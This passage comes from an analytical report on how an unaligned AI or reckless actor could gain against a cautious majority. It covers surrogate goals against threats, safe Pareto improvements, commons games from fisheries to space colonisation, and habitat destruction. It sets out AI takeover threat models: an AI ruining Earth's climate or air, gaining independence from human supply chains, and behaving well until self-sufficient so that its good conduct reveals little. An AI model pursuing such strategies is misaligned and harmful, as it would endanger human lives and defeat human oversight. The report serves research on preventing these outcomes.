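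Suppose that leaving the market would cost Bob $300 and be worth $200 to Alice, that the adverts would cost Alice $100 and Bob $500, and that Bob's agent gives in 60% of the time. If Alice threatens to run the adverts, Bob loses $380 on average and she gains $80. If she threatens to burn $100 instead, Bob loses $180 on average and she still gains $80. Bob's agent could give Alice a reason to switch by treating a threat to burn $99 like a threat to spend $100 on adverts.

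The same method could in principle work against a threat to destroy the world. Y would lose its 1% by carrying out that threat, so the substitute would be a threat by Y to destroy only that 1%. Suppose Y demands half of everything and X gives in half the time. Under the original threat, each side averages 25%. Under the substitute, Y still averages 25% but X averages 74.5%, because X keeps its 99% when it refuses.

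X still loses half of everything whenever it gives in to a threat. A surrogate goal can prevent the world's destruction, but it doesn't protect the majority's share, so it doesn't make the strategy-stealing assumption hold.

X's AI would also have to be willing to hand over half the world to stop Y from burning 1% of it. The people it acts for would be strongly tempted to override it, and if Y expects them to, Y will go back to threatening the whole world. Baumann's post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, points out that the outcome depends on what the threatener believes about the target's goals. The target could therefore pretend to have different goals, but the threatener might see through the pretence.

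Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could treat the two kinds of threat alike. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. They tried simply telling a model to adopt the surrogate goal, and they tried training it to respond in the right way. They also tried a procedure in three steps, each in a separate context:

- The model decides whether the scenario contains a threat to burn money.
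- If so, it rewrites the scenario with the ordinary threat that the burning stands for.
- It then responds to the rewritten scenario without knowing that anyone has changed it.

The last step matters because a model may give in less often if it has information that the threat is harmless to its user. Training and the three-step procedure both matched the model's ordinary behaviour far better than plain instructions did. The procedure also had the fewest side effects. It changed the models' responses by at most about 1–5% in situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, compared with about 9% for the trained models.

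The experiment used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now old. GPT-3.5 often refused to do the rewriting, so only 55 of the 101 scenarios had usable responses. In early trials, some models seemed never to give in to threats, while even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones. The researchers had to adjust the instructions to get varied and sensible behaviour. They tested only the target's side, so their results don't show whether threateners would switch to the harmless threat.

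### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are an example of what Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer (2022) called a safe Pareto improvement. A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if this holds however the parties would have bargained, so they can accept it without agreeing on who would have won.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) analyses a version of the game of Chicken in which a driver who dares while the other swerves gets 5 and the other gets 1. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each driver 3 on average. But if each driver expects the other to swerve anyway, both expect to get 5 and reject the coin toss.

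Sauerberg and Oesterheld instead have the drivers play the game on paper first. Each writes down "dare" or "swerve", and both have committed themselves to acting on the result in a fixed way. The payoffs change as follows, with player 1's payoff first:

| What the players choose | Original game | Game on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
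| Player 1 swerves, player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the choices compare exactly as before. A player who would have dared in the original game has the same reason to write "dare". But no outcome is worse for anyone, and most are better.

The extra value comes from letting player 2 concede, which it would never do on its own. Conceding gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. If player 1 writes "dare" and player 2 writes "swerve", player 2 concedes and player 1 transfers 3 of its payoff to player 2, leaving player 1 with 5 and player 2 with 3. If both write "dare", a lottery makes them actually crash with probability 5/12 and swerve otherwise. They cannot agree to remove the penalty for daring entirely, because both would then be more willing to write "dare".

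The players can also avoid the real crash but keep its penalty by selling an outsider a contract that pays out if both write "dare". In a version of Chicken without the option to concede, the players' payoffs add up to −18 if they crash and 6 otherwise. If both write "dare", they pay the outsider the difference of 24 instead of crashing. If the outsider thinks each player has a one-in-six chance of daring, the contract is worth 24/36, or about 0.67. The players keep this price whatever happens. In Christiano's example, though, X and Y would have to hand the outsider the whole world instead of destroying it, and if X and Y are everybody, there is no outsider.

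Safe Pareto improvements can also take the form of renegotiation. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies this form, in which the parties bargain as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they look for an outcome that is better for both than the conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which A and B are deciding whose values a future AI will have. A demands 50%. B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. These demands are incompatible, so the world ends. If both have agreed to renegotiate, they make the same demands and fail to agree, but then each tries to take control without using doomsday devices. They could go further and accept the result of a simulated war.

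### Why the parties might refuse

A safe Pareto improvement leaves each party's demands unchanged, but the prospect of one may lead the parties to demand more in the first place. B might accept 60% if failure meant the end of the world, but hold out for 80% if it meant only a simulated war. DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, as when people take less care of property they have insured. If A expects B to demand more, A may prefer to leave the real danger in place.

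One safeguard is for B to make the same demands whether or not A takes part. This may not be enough, because expecting A to take part could lead B to demand more in both cases. For example, B could demand 60% either way, when it might have demanded 50% if it had known from the start that A would refuse. DiGiovanni also considers a stricter condition, that B must demand what it would have demanded with that knowledge. Researchers haven't settled which condition is needed.

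Timing matters for the same reason. An AI that already has a surrogate goal when it sets its demands will worry about provoking threats against that goal. If people set the demands first and add the surrogate goal later, they can ask for more than they would dare if threats could hurt them.

The parties may also insist on different improvements, which brings back the bargaining problem they were trying to avoid. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested their methods on 50,000 randomly generated games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Safe Pareto improvements were available much more often with their new methods than with earlier methods. But allowing payments tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to use, because money can shift the gains from one party to the other.

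All this assumes that the parties would play the new game the same way as the old one. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states this as a formal assumption about games that have the same structure and contain no clearly inferior actions. The assumption is reasonable for an AI that cares only about average payoffs, but people might behave differently when a crash loses them 2 instead of 9, even if every other payoff has changed in proportion.

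It is unclear whether today's AI systems would make good use of these ideas. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk have the informal impression that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about them. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out a plan to test whether models make commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements later.

### When the threatener guesses wrong

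The replies differ in what Y has to predict about X, and in what happens if Y gets it wrong:

| X's reply | What Y has to predict | If Y is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening to punish Y | That X will really do it | Y runs the risk, and both may lose everything |
| Never giving in | That X will refuse | Y commits itself, X refuses, and the world ends |
| Building a record of refusals | That X will act as it did before | The same |
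| Adopting a surrogate goal | That X's AI will respond to the harmless threat as it would to the real one | Y goes back to the real threat |
| Renegotiating after a failure | That X will keep its side of the agreement | Y may refuse to take part, and the original danger remains |

A policy of never giving in deters threats only if the other side can predict it very accurately. Suppose X will always refuse, but Y knows only that one in twenty coalitions like X would give in. That 5% chance is above the 2% that Y needs, so Y makes its threat, X refuses, and the world ends.

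Now suppose Y can examine X with a test that is right 90% of the time. If the test indicates that X will refuse, Y lowers its estimate of the chance that X will give in to about 0.6% and makes no threat. If the test indicates that X will give in, Y raises its estimate to about 32% and makes the threat. An X that would in fact refuse gets this second result one time in ten, so it still faces a 10% chance of ruin because Y has misjudged it.

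If Y believes X has a surrogate goal, that mistake destroys less. Y still threatens X one time in ten and X still refuses, but Y destroys only its own 1%. Surrogate goals and refusal could therefore work well together, provided Y thinks the harmless threat is as likely to succeed as the real one. Disarming Y beforehand would work whatever Y believed, but X would have to find the weapon in time.

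## Using up what everyone shares

An actor that uses up a shared resource keeps what it takes, so it doesn't have to convince anyone, as an actor making a threat does. A commons is a resource that several parties can use up and none can keep the others out of, such as a fishery, an open pasture or unclaimed land. Whoever catches an extra fish gets the whole fish, but everyone who fishes there shares the loss of its offspring.

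An actor that cares little about next year's stock, like the company that shared a lake with a fishing village, can therefore gain at the expense of those who care more.

### A fishery with unequal patience

Levhari and Mirman (1980) studied this problem in *The Great Fish War* with a model of two countries that fish the same waters. If an amount y remains after both have fished, next year's stock is y^a, where a is between 0 and 1. On this scale, an unfished stock settles at 1. Each country's satisfaction is the logarithm of its catch, so a 1% larger catch adds the same satisfaction whether the catch is large or small. The two countries' discount factors are b₁ and b₂.

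Suppose a country leaves 1% more fish in the water. Next year's stock rises by about a%, the following year's by a²%, and so on. If each country always takes the same fraction of the stock, its catches rise by the same percentages. Compared with a 1% larger catch today, these later gains are worth

ab + (ab)² + (ab)³ + … = ab/(1 − ab)

This comes to 9 for a patient country whose ab is 0.9, and to 1 for an impatient country whose ab is 0.5. The patient country stops fishing when the number of fish left is nine times its catch, and the impatient country stops when the number left equals its catch. So when nine fish are left, the patient country has caught one and the impatient country has caught nine. Of the 19 fish, the patient country gets 5.3% and the impatient country gets 47.4%.

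Rettieva's *Bioresource management problem with asymmetric players* gives the general solution. If p is the patient country's ab and q is the impatient country's, the patient country takes q(1 − p)/(p + q − pq) of the stock and the impatient one takes p(1 − q)/(p + q − pq). With p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, the fractions are 0.05/0.95 and 0.45/0.95, the same as above.

| Values of ab | First country takes | Second country takes | Left in the water |
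|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 81.8% |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 5.3% | 47.4% | 47.4% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

If the patient country copied its rival and fished as if its own ab were 0.5, its catch in the first year would be more than six times as large. But the stock would shrink so much that, by the patient country's own values, copying would be as bad as losing about 73% of every catch.

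### Sparing fish for a rival

The impatient country takes half of whatever the patient one leaves. If the patient country stopped fishing altogether, its rival would raise its catch from 47.4% to 50% of the stock, an increase equal to half of the fish the patient country had spared. A rival with an ab of 0.9 would take only a tenth of them. Restraint in a commons therefore benefits less restrained users, and the less a rival cares about the stock, the more it takes of what others spare.

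The patient country can offer to catch less if the impatient country does the same. Suppose it halves its own catch to 2.6% of the stock, on condition that the impatient country takes only 37.4%. The impatient country is then just as well off as before, because a larger future stock makes up for its smaller catch today. The deal leaves 60% of the fish in the water, which is as good for the patient country as quadrupling every one of its catches. Both countries can gain from such deals, but the patient one has to give up half of a catch that was already small. Rettieva applied Nash's bargaining rule to this fishery and also concludes that the rule favours the less patient player over a long horizon.

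Punishment is the other obvious remedy. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, analysed strategies that depend on players' past behaviour and gave conditions under which they lead to efficient use of the fishery. But a punishment that comes late barely deters an impatient country. With an annual discount factor of 0.5, a loss ten years away counts for 0.1% of the same loss today. As *Evolution of Impatience* points out, threats of future retaliation can coerce a patient player but not an impatient one, so impatience can be an advantage.

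A small actor can also gain without being impatient, if the others cooperate with each other. Suppose Christiano's 99 human groups and one AI all have an ab of 0.9. If everyone fishes alone, each takes 0.9% of the stock, and only 8% remains. If the human groups agree to fish as a single country, 82% remains, but the AI takes 9.1%, as much as all 99 groups together, so its share of the catch rises from 1% to 50%. *A Coalitional Great Fish War Model with Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (Alderborn and Marín-Solano, 2025) describes the general rule that an outsider takes m times as much as each member of a coalition of m.

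Any human group would want to leave such a coalition, because on its own it could take 8.3% of the stock instead of 0.09%. For this reason, in the standard model, where players are equally patient, no agreement among more than two is stable. *A great fish war model with asymmetric players* (Breton and Keoula, 2014) finds that unequal patience doesn't make larger agreements stable either, according to Alderborn and Marín-Solano. So the majority needs a way to bind its own members as well as its rival.

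These numbers exaggerate what a small actor could do where taking the resource is expensive. In the model, an AI with 1% of the resources can catch as much as everyone else put together, but with 1% of the boats it might manage only 1% of the catch. Evidence from real fisheries is mixed. Alderborn and Marín-Solano cite a study in which impatient Brazilian shrimp fishers used more destructive gear, and another from Zanzibar in which impatient fishers did less damage, possibly because they had invested less in equipment.

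As with saving, the AI may be more patient than people, and people might be the ones who overfish. But a patient actor has no reason to spare a stock it doesn't need. If fish stocks grow at 5% a year and factories at 20%, an AI that wants only paperclips should sell all the fish and build factories. People who need fish to eat, or a living Earth for other reasons, cannot treat these as just another investment.

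### Hanson's race for the stars

The largest commons is unclaimed space. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models how colonists would spread through it, partly to explain why astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations. In the model, a "seed" lands at an "oasis" such as a star, grows into a colony, and later launches more seeds. A colony can launch many seeds, or spend the same resources on fewer seeds that fly faster or survive better.

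Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce property rights in empty oases, so whoever lands first keeps them. He also assumes that colonists differ in their values, or that their values can change, and that the race lasts long enough for the fastest to dominate the frontier.

Suppose each colony at the frontier launches 1,000 seeds, of which two survive. The number of colonies then doubles every generation. If one colony put more resources into speed and launched only enough seeds for one to survive, its numbers would hold steady while its descendants pulled ahead and became the new frontier. This continues until only one seed from each colony survives on average, which leaves no surplus to trade for speed.

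If one plain seed in a trillion survives a journey, a seed that faces half the risk per light year survives one time in a million. A colony should therefore be willing to spend up to a million times as many resources on the safer seed.

Hanson concludes that colonists at the frontier would mainly value whatever keeps them at the frontier. Descendants who fell behind but kept those values would hurry after it instead of building lasting civilisations. He compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves most of the slow-burning trunks. Resources that cannot support fast growth would survive, and slower colonists with other values might use them later. A second wave at 79% of the original speed would reach about half the volume that the first wave reached, and one at 95% would reach about 86%. Cautious actors could therefore live on what remains, but they would have only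 the resources that the first wave did not want.

In an email exchange with Hanson in March 1998, Wei Dai questioned how far the pressure for speed would extend. He suggested each region would concentrate its resources on its borders, leaving the interior relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that the interior would stay untouched for long, but said someone would have to work out a model to find out.

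### Burning a galaxy for a little more speed

Carlsmith imagines an actor that arrives in a new galaxy and burns it as fast as possible to reach the next one 1% faster. Such a small gain could be decisive. Suppose two actors start four light years apart, one travels 1% faster, and whoever arrives first keeps what it finds. The slower actor gets a ball of space about 400 light years across (our galaxy is about 100,000 light years across), and the faster one gets everything else.

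The actors below start on equal terms. Each gets half of the galaxies if they travel at the same speed, but a faster one gets almost all of them. A paperclip maximiser measures its success by how much remains to turn into paperclips, while an actor with power-maximising values measures it by how many galaxies it has reached.

| Who burns galaxies for speed | Paperclip maximiser, if burning uses up 20% | Paperclip maximiser, if burning uses up 90% | Power maximiser |
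|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Only this actor | 80 | 10 | 100 |
| Both | 40 | 5 | 50 |
| Only its rival | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A paperclip maximiser always prefers a world where neither side burns to one where both do. If burning uses up 90% of each galaxy, the maximiser would not want to start, provided that it trusted its rival not to burn either. If burning uses up only 20%, the maximiser would still welcome an agreement not to burn, but it would be tempted to cheat, so the agreement would need enforcement.

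The power maximiser gains nothing from mutual restraint, since it reaches 50 of the 100 galaxies with or without it. Like the country that enjoys having weapons, it has no reason to sign a treaty.

The two sides might still be able to strike a different bargain, in which the cautious side lets the power maximiser burn 60 galaxies uncontested and the power maximiser leaves the other 40 alone. The power maximiser would get 60 galaxies instead of 50, and the cautious side would keep 40 intact galaxies instead of the equivalent of 5. This deal divides the commons into private property, so it works only if each side can hold its own part.

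### If defence wins in space

A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thinks there is about an 80% chance that defence is dominant in space in most respects, and therefore expects that leaving power maximisers unchecked would lose only about 20% of the value. An attacker has to send its forces across enormous distances, while a defender can build on the spot, so spending a small part of a galaxy's resources on defence might be enough to keep the rest.

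However, a strong defence protects only what an actor already holds, and does not determine who reaches an empty galaxy first. Hanson's model already assumes that whoever lands on an oasis first keeps it, and its colonists still burn almost everything they can for speed. The 20% figure therefore leaves out any value cautious actors lose in the race. If they lost a quarter of the value that way even when defence was dominant, the total expected loss would be 40%.

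A better reply to Hanson is that cautious actors can burn galaxies too, and stop before they run out. The expansion of the universe limits how far anyone can travel. Near that limit, extra speed gains little because few unclaimed galaxies lie ahead. The first half of the distance to the limit encloses only an eighth of the volume, so an actor that burned everything it passed there would still have seven eighths of its territory ahead. A rival that kept burning would gain some territory at the boundary between them, but would have less distance in which to use its extra speed. The cautious side can therefore copy most of the strategy with moderate losses, as long as its probes reliably stop burning when they should.

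They also have to leave on time. The same commenter warns that a race to launch probes could penalise people who want to reflect first. Christiano argued that a delay of a few decades hardly affects how much colonists can eventually reach. That is plausible if nobody else is racing. But if two actors start from the same place and travel at the same speed, the one that leaves ten years later reaches everything ten years after the other. Under Hanson's rule, it gets only what the other did not claim. Launching first and deciding later what to do with the galaxies would avoid this penalty, but only if people can send new instructions that the probes will obey. An early launch could also make it harder to put safeguards in place everywhere.

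The commenter also worries about vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. If a small actor could trigger it, the majority would need to police every place where someone might try, even if defence were dominant.

### Where a power maximiser might come from

Few people would deliberately build an AI that wants only to expand, because anyone who pays for a fleet of probes probably wants something back, such as knowledge, protection or a place to live. It is easier to imagine someone building one by accident. A company might train an AI to increase its revenue or computing power because growth is easy to measure, and the AI might come to value growth itself, which would be a fairly ordinary failure of alignment.

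Selection could also produce such an actor from a varied population without anybody intending it. This selection is stronger over more generations. A lineage of probes that is 1% faster than the others finishes about 100 hops ahead if crossing the galaxy takes 10,000 short hops, but only a fiftieth of a hop ahead if it takes two long ones.

*Relativistic Colonization* discusses Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg's argument that a single solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy. Each probe would then copy itself and send more probes to the stars around it. Probes would cover most of the distance in one hop, so selection would have little opportunity to act. *Space races* contrasts this with Hanson's short hops in the same way, but adds that competition within a civilisation might still change its strategy. Software also doesn't have to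 mutate as living things do. A probe can carry many copies of its instructions and compare them, so a designer who wants to preserve its goals has a good chance of doing so.

Selection could still happen before departure. On Earth, an AI that copied itself every week would go through about 50 generations in a year, and companies might keep the variants that grew fastest. Even then, the fastest-growing variant might just be one that cooperates well with its customers. *The Great Filter* suggests that colonists would face similar pressures later, with competition favouring fast, risky probes that might reach a large unclaimed territory first.

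Hanson (2008) argues that whether our descendants strip their surroundings or use them sustainably depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. For power maximisers, that era probably comes before the first long-range launches, while people can still inspect the probes and stop them from leaving. Stopping a probe already travelling at nearly the speed of light would require catching up with it.

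## Destroying a habitat that only humans need

The Earth is also a commons, and people have nowhere else to live. They need breathable air, crops, fresh water and a narrow range of temperatures. Machines need electricity, chips, cooling and repairs, and they might get all of these without a living biosphere. This difference is the habitat asymmetry. Because of it, a group of people and a group of machines don't meet the requirement in Taylor's theorem that the two groups be able to trade places.

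An AI could gain from the ruin of the habitat in three ways:

- As a weapon, to get rid of people who stand in its way.
- As a threat, to win concessions in return for leaving the habitat alone. The AI would keep its own share if it carried out the threat, which makes it easier to believe than a threat to destroy the whole world.
- As a side effect of industry that nobody restrains. The AI would gain from the industry, and would not have to want anyone dead.

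### How much heat the Earth can shed

Almost all the energy industry uses ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts humanity's energy use at 633 exajoules a year, or about 2 × 10¹³ watts. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, 6,000 times as much. Industry at 60 times today's scale would therefore add 1% to the heat the Earth must radiate. This assumes a source such as nuclear fusion, because solar panels mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway.

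A planet radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so it has to warm by about a quarter of a percent to radiate 1% more. The Earth's average surface temperature is 288 kelvins (15 °C), so that means warming by about 0.7 degrees. If industry adds heat equal to a fraction f of the absorbed sunlight, the new temperature is 288 × (1 + f)^(1/4) kelvins.

| Energy use compared with today | Added to absorbed sunlight | Warming before feedbacks |
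|---|---|---|
| 60 times | 1% | 0.7 degrees |
| 120 times | 2% | 1.4 degrees |
| 240 times | 4% | 2.8 degrees |
| 480 times | 8% | 5.6 degrees |
| 960 times | 16% | 11 degrees |
| 1,920 times | 32% | 21 degrees |
| 3,840 times | 63% | 38 degrees |

In saturated air at 35 °C, sweat no longer cools the body, and even a healthy person dies within hours. With 11 degrees of warming, the hottest weeks of the year would probably bring such conditions to much of the land where people now live, and many crops would fail before that point. It would therefore take only four doublings to turn a slightly warmer planet into one hostile to most people. Feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour in warmer air, would probably more than double the warming in the table and reduce the number of doublings needed to two or three. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) models this kind of growth on Earth-like planets,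 from the first damage to living things to the loss of liquid water.

Machines can withstand more heat than people. Processors commonly run at 70 or 80 °C, and a silicon solar panel loses about 0.4% of its output for each degree of warming, so 21 degrees would reduce its output by about 8%. But cooling gets harder as the surroundings approach the temperature of the chip, and in the last row of the table the average surface temperature is 53 °C. Machines on Earth might therefore have about two more doublings of energy use than people before the heat became a serious problem for them too. Further growth would have to happen elsewhere. Nachtrieb and Smith set their outer limit at the boiling point of water, which the formula above puts at about 11,000 times today's energy use.

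Solar power avoids most of the heat, but it needs land. A panel that converts 20% of sunlight yields about 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. Industry at 60 times today's scale would need 30 million square kilometres of panels, a fifth of all land and roughly twice the area of the world's cropland. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes such a future. Machines become the main producers and consumers, and solar panels earn more than crops on the same land. Food runs short, and pollution that poisons people but not machines spreads in some regions. Most people eventually starve, although nobody set out to kill them.

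How soon this could happen depends on how fast energy use grows. It has grown by about 2.1% a year since 1964, and at that rate a 60-fold increase would take about 190 years. Nachtrieb and Smith consider 15% a year, the recent growth rate of AI's electricity use, which would shorten this to just under 30 years. That seems too fast, because they apply AI's growth rate to all the energy humanity uses, and AI accounted for only 1.5% of electricity in 2024. Starting from that smaller base, AI alone would take about 70 years to reach the same level.

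Automated factories could make industry grow much faster. *The industrial explosion* argues that small machines can copy themselves faster than large ones, just as bacteria reproduce faster than larger organisms. Designers would therefore keep making machines smaller and faster until they reached physical limits. If industry doubled every year, it would reach 60 times today's scale in about six years and 960 times in about ten.

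People who control 99% of resources could treat waste heat as an ordinary pollution problem and set a limit. Suppose they hold their industry at 60 times today's scale, while an unaligned AI that starts with 1% of today's industry ignores the limit. The AI's industry would overtake theirs during its thirteenth doubling, when its waste heat has only begun to matter. To keep their share, people would have to enforce the limit on the AI or move their growth off the planet.

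### Whether an indifferent AI would spare the Earth

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares argues that an AI that neither likes nor dislikes people would kill them anyway. It could burn the biosphere for fuel. If it surrounded the sun with collectors, the Earth would freeze. Soares points out that the AI doesn't have to choose between these sources, since it gains from any source that yields more energy than it takes to collect. It would also have a reason to stop people from building a rival AI.

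Burning the biosphere would give an AI little energy, though. By Soares's own figure, quoted from memory, burning a square metre of it yields about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same area. Christiano replied that killing everyone might increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. He thought rapid industrial growth was quite likely to wreck the climate, and found this a much more plausible cause of death than collectors around the sun. But he guessed that keeping the Earth livable would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year. A trillionth of the world's income is about $100 a year, and human societies spend far more than that on all sorts of causes. So he thinks the outcome depends mainly on whether the AI cares about people even slightly.

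Another commenter replied that the AI could prevent a rival AI without killing anybody, because assigning several AI guards to every living person would take few resources compared with keeping that person alive.

Ryan Greenblatt reaches similar figures in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thinks that after a takeover, an AI could preserve the Earth using less than a billionth of the resources it would eventually control. Keeping people alive in shelters would take less, and keeping them only as digital copies might take a trillionth. He first estimated about a 25% chance that industrial growth would kill a large fraction of people and a 15% chance that it would kill everyone, then raised these to roughly 35% and 25% in a later comment. He describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative, so the numbers mostly just show that he considers both survival and extinction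 plausible.

The disagreement is partly about what it means for an AI to care slightly about people. One commenter compared the AI to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents. The shopper buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples. Likewise, an AI that preferred a world with people in it, but preferred an extra galaxy more, would take the galaxy, even though a galaxy might be only a billionth of the reachable universe. Greenblatt answered that he had in mind an AI that would give up a small fraction of its resources however rich it became, and that most people would not kill everyone on Earth for another galaxy. Both kinds of preference seem possible, and nobody knows which kind training would produce. Soares doubts that either would appear by luck, because he thinks making an AI care a tiny bit is almost as hard as aligning it completely.

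Competition weakens the argument that restraint sacrifices little. A group of AI systems loses almost nothing from a month's delay if they all wait. But suppose one spares the Earth and its rival does not. The rival ends the month 6% larger if industry doubles every year, and twice as large if industry doubles every month. Christiano considered conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Greenblatt lists an industrial race as a case where slight concern for people would not be enough, as well as impatience, which makes even a month's delay a serious loss.

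In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin objects that people would fight back, so an industrial boom is unlikely to kill them while they stand by. He expects a takeover to cause either relatively few deaths or extinction. People do resist in Critch and Tsimerman's story, but only after they have lost their jobs and political power and machines greatly outnumber them. Levin's objection is convincing while people still hold most of the world's resources, but less so if they lose those resources gradually, with no single moment when a fight looks necessary.

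### Weapons an attacker need not defend against

O'Keefe's *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* applies the asymmetry to deliberate attacks. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human attackers need a defence against their own weapons, because others copy them.
2. People depend on biological processes, and machines do not. A weapon that exploits only this dependence would not endanger an AI much, even if people copied it.
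3. The AI therefore needs no defence against such a weapon, and the prospect of people copying it would not deter an attack.

O'Keefe's example, which he calls crude, is an atmosphere that people cannot breathe. People would have to spend enormous amounts on controlled environments, and at a minimum, most of them would die. He adds the condition that the AI no longer needs human labour for its upkeep, since otherwise it would be destroying its own workforce.

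A commenter thought that people already had the technology to make the planet unfit for civilisation, and that the only defence so far had been to persuade one another not to use it. The commenter argued that we can learn little from wars between humans, because the winner wants somewhere pleasant to live afterwards, and that the way people have treated rainforests and buffalo might be a better guide. O'Keefe agreed that the calculation changes dramatically if an AI doesn't need a habitable Earth, but still thought it worth asking what people could defend, such as their control over nuclear weapons.

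The argument is weaker when the majority has AI systems of its own. If an AI with 1% of all resources made the Earth uninhabitable, it would kill the people in the aligned coalition but leave most of the coalition's machines running. Those machines would have up to 99 times the attacker's resources and would no longer have people to protect. The attack makes sense only if the machines stop working without people, or if the attacker can take them over.

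The coalition could reduce the temptation by telling its machines in advance what to do if their principals die. But nobody can correct an AI that can carry on without living principals, so a false report of their deaths could be disastrous.

### What machines need from people

The asymmetry might also run the other way, as Christiano noted. A post from AI Impacts argues that because AI systems draw electricity from an external grid and people run the power plants, an AI would probably doom itself too if everyone suddenly died. A commenter agrees that an AI would need the Earth to remain hospitable to people for some time, but objects that the post doesn't try to estimate how long. An AI that understood the problem would make sure it could run its own supply chain before it harmed anyone.

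In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes a milestone that matches O'Keefe's condition: a population of AI systems that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. In January 2026 she thought this plausible within five to ten years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she debates the forecast with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who believes that self-sufficient AI might never arrive. They discuss the shortcomings of today's humanoid robots, the profits that might drive automation, and tacit knowledge, meaning skills that workers have but nobody has written down.

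People could try to exploit the dependence through power, chips or repairs:

- Cutting off power works fastest. Backup generators might keep a data centre going for days, but not for years. The same grid also pumps water and refrigerates food, so people would suffer if they had to shut down a whole region to stop one AI. An AI with its own solar panels and batteries would be harder to stop.
- Cutting off chips is slower but hurts people less. Most of the most advanced AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, and those factories depend on lithography machines that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes. However, chips that are already installed would keep working. If a tenth of them failed each year, half would still be running after six and a half years.
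- Refusing to do repairs falls somewhere in between. People still do most of the work of building and maintaining power plants, factories and data centres. This dependence lasts only as long as robots cannot do that work, which is the main thing Cotra and Lee disagree about.

For now, the asymmetry mostly favours people. But an AI could become independent without replacing the whole world economy. It might only need to control a few power plants, data centres and robot factories, and run on salvaged chips until it could make new ones. An AI that planned to become independent would have good reason to behave well in the meantime, so people could infer little from its current good behaviour about what it would do later.

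### Shelters, stored food and preserved people

Machines also need carefully controlled conditions, but people usually provide these indoors. A chip factory filters its air and controls its temperature, whereas most farms are open to the weather. The obvious defence is to protect people in the same way, starting with their food supply.

A person can live for a year on the energy in about 250 kilograms of grain. A year's supply for eight billion people is two billion tonnes, roughly two thirds of the world's annual harvest. At $250 a tonne, the grain would cost $500 billion, not counting storage or whatever else a healthy diet needs. Rich countries could afford to build this stockpile over a decade or so. It would get people through a lost harvest but would not help much if the farmland never recovered.

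Permanent shelters have to produce food as well as store it. The human body uses about 100 watts. If indoor farms turn 2% of their electricity into food, each person needs 5 kilowatts for food alone, and eight billion people need 4 × 10¹³ watts. That is twice the energy humanity uses today, so sheltering everyone is not yet feasible. An industry 60 times larger than today's could do it with about 3% of its energy, and one 960 times larger with 0.2%. The defence would therefore take only a small share of industry's energy by about the time waste heat makes it necessary, though whoever controls the industry would have to be willing to supply that energy. An attack could come long before then, when shelters would hold only a small part of the population.

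The defence that takes the fewest resources in Greenblatt's ranking is to preserve people in some form and revive them later. An AI might freeze their brains, or scan them and run digital copies. Nobody has yet revived a frozen human brain or made a working copy of one. If scanning ever worked, the aligned coalition could store scans in many places and leave its machines to restore the habitat and the people.

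Not everybody would accept a digital copy as survival. Greenblatt doesn't count it as death if the person agrees to it or would be content with it on reflection, but does if they would still object. One commenter on his notes thought it reasonable for an AI to make the copies first, arguing that most people would approve once they understood the situation. This would be a poor rule for an intent-aligned AI, because it overrides people's wishes. A threat against the habitat would be much less effective against people who regard a copy as themselves, but it would frighten everyone else as much as before. The coalition would have to decide how much to concede on their behalf.

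## Reckless people with obedient AI

So far this report has mostly treated the aligned coalition as a cautious majority facing a reckless AI. But the coalition includes people, and some would take risks that others would refuse. Aligning every AI system would not change this. An intent-aligned AI tries to do what its principal wants, so it accepts the risks its principal is willing to take.

Suppose two people own equally capable AI systems, and each system finds a project that would double its owner's influence but has a 5% chance of killing everyone. Both systems report the odds honestly. One owner rejects the project, the other approves it, and each system obeys. The second owner has used a value-dependent strategy, although both systems are aligned. If three of Christiano's 99 human groups have leaders like the second owner, the cautious groups face four reckless actors instead of one.

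Good advice from an AI would stop a reckless owner only if the owner had misjudged the risk, so it matters why people endanger others.

### Leaders who will lose power anyway

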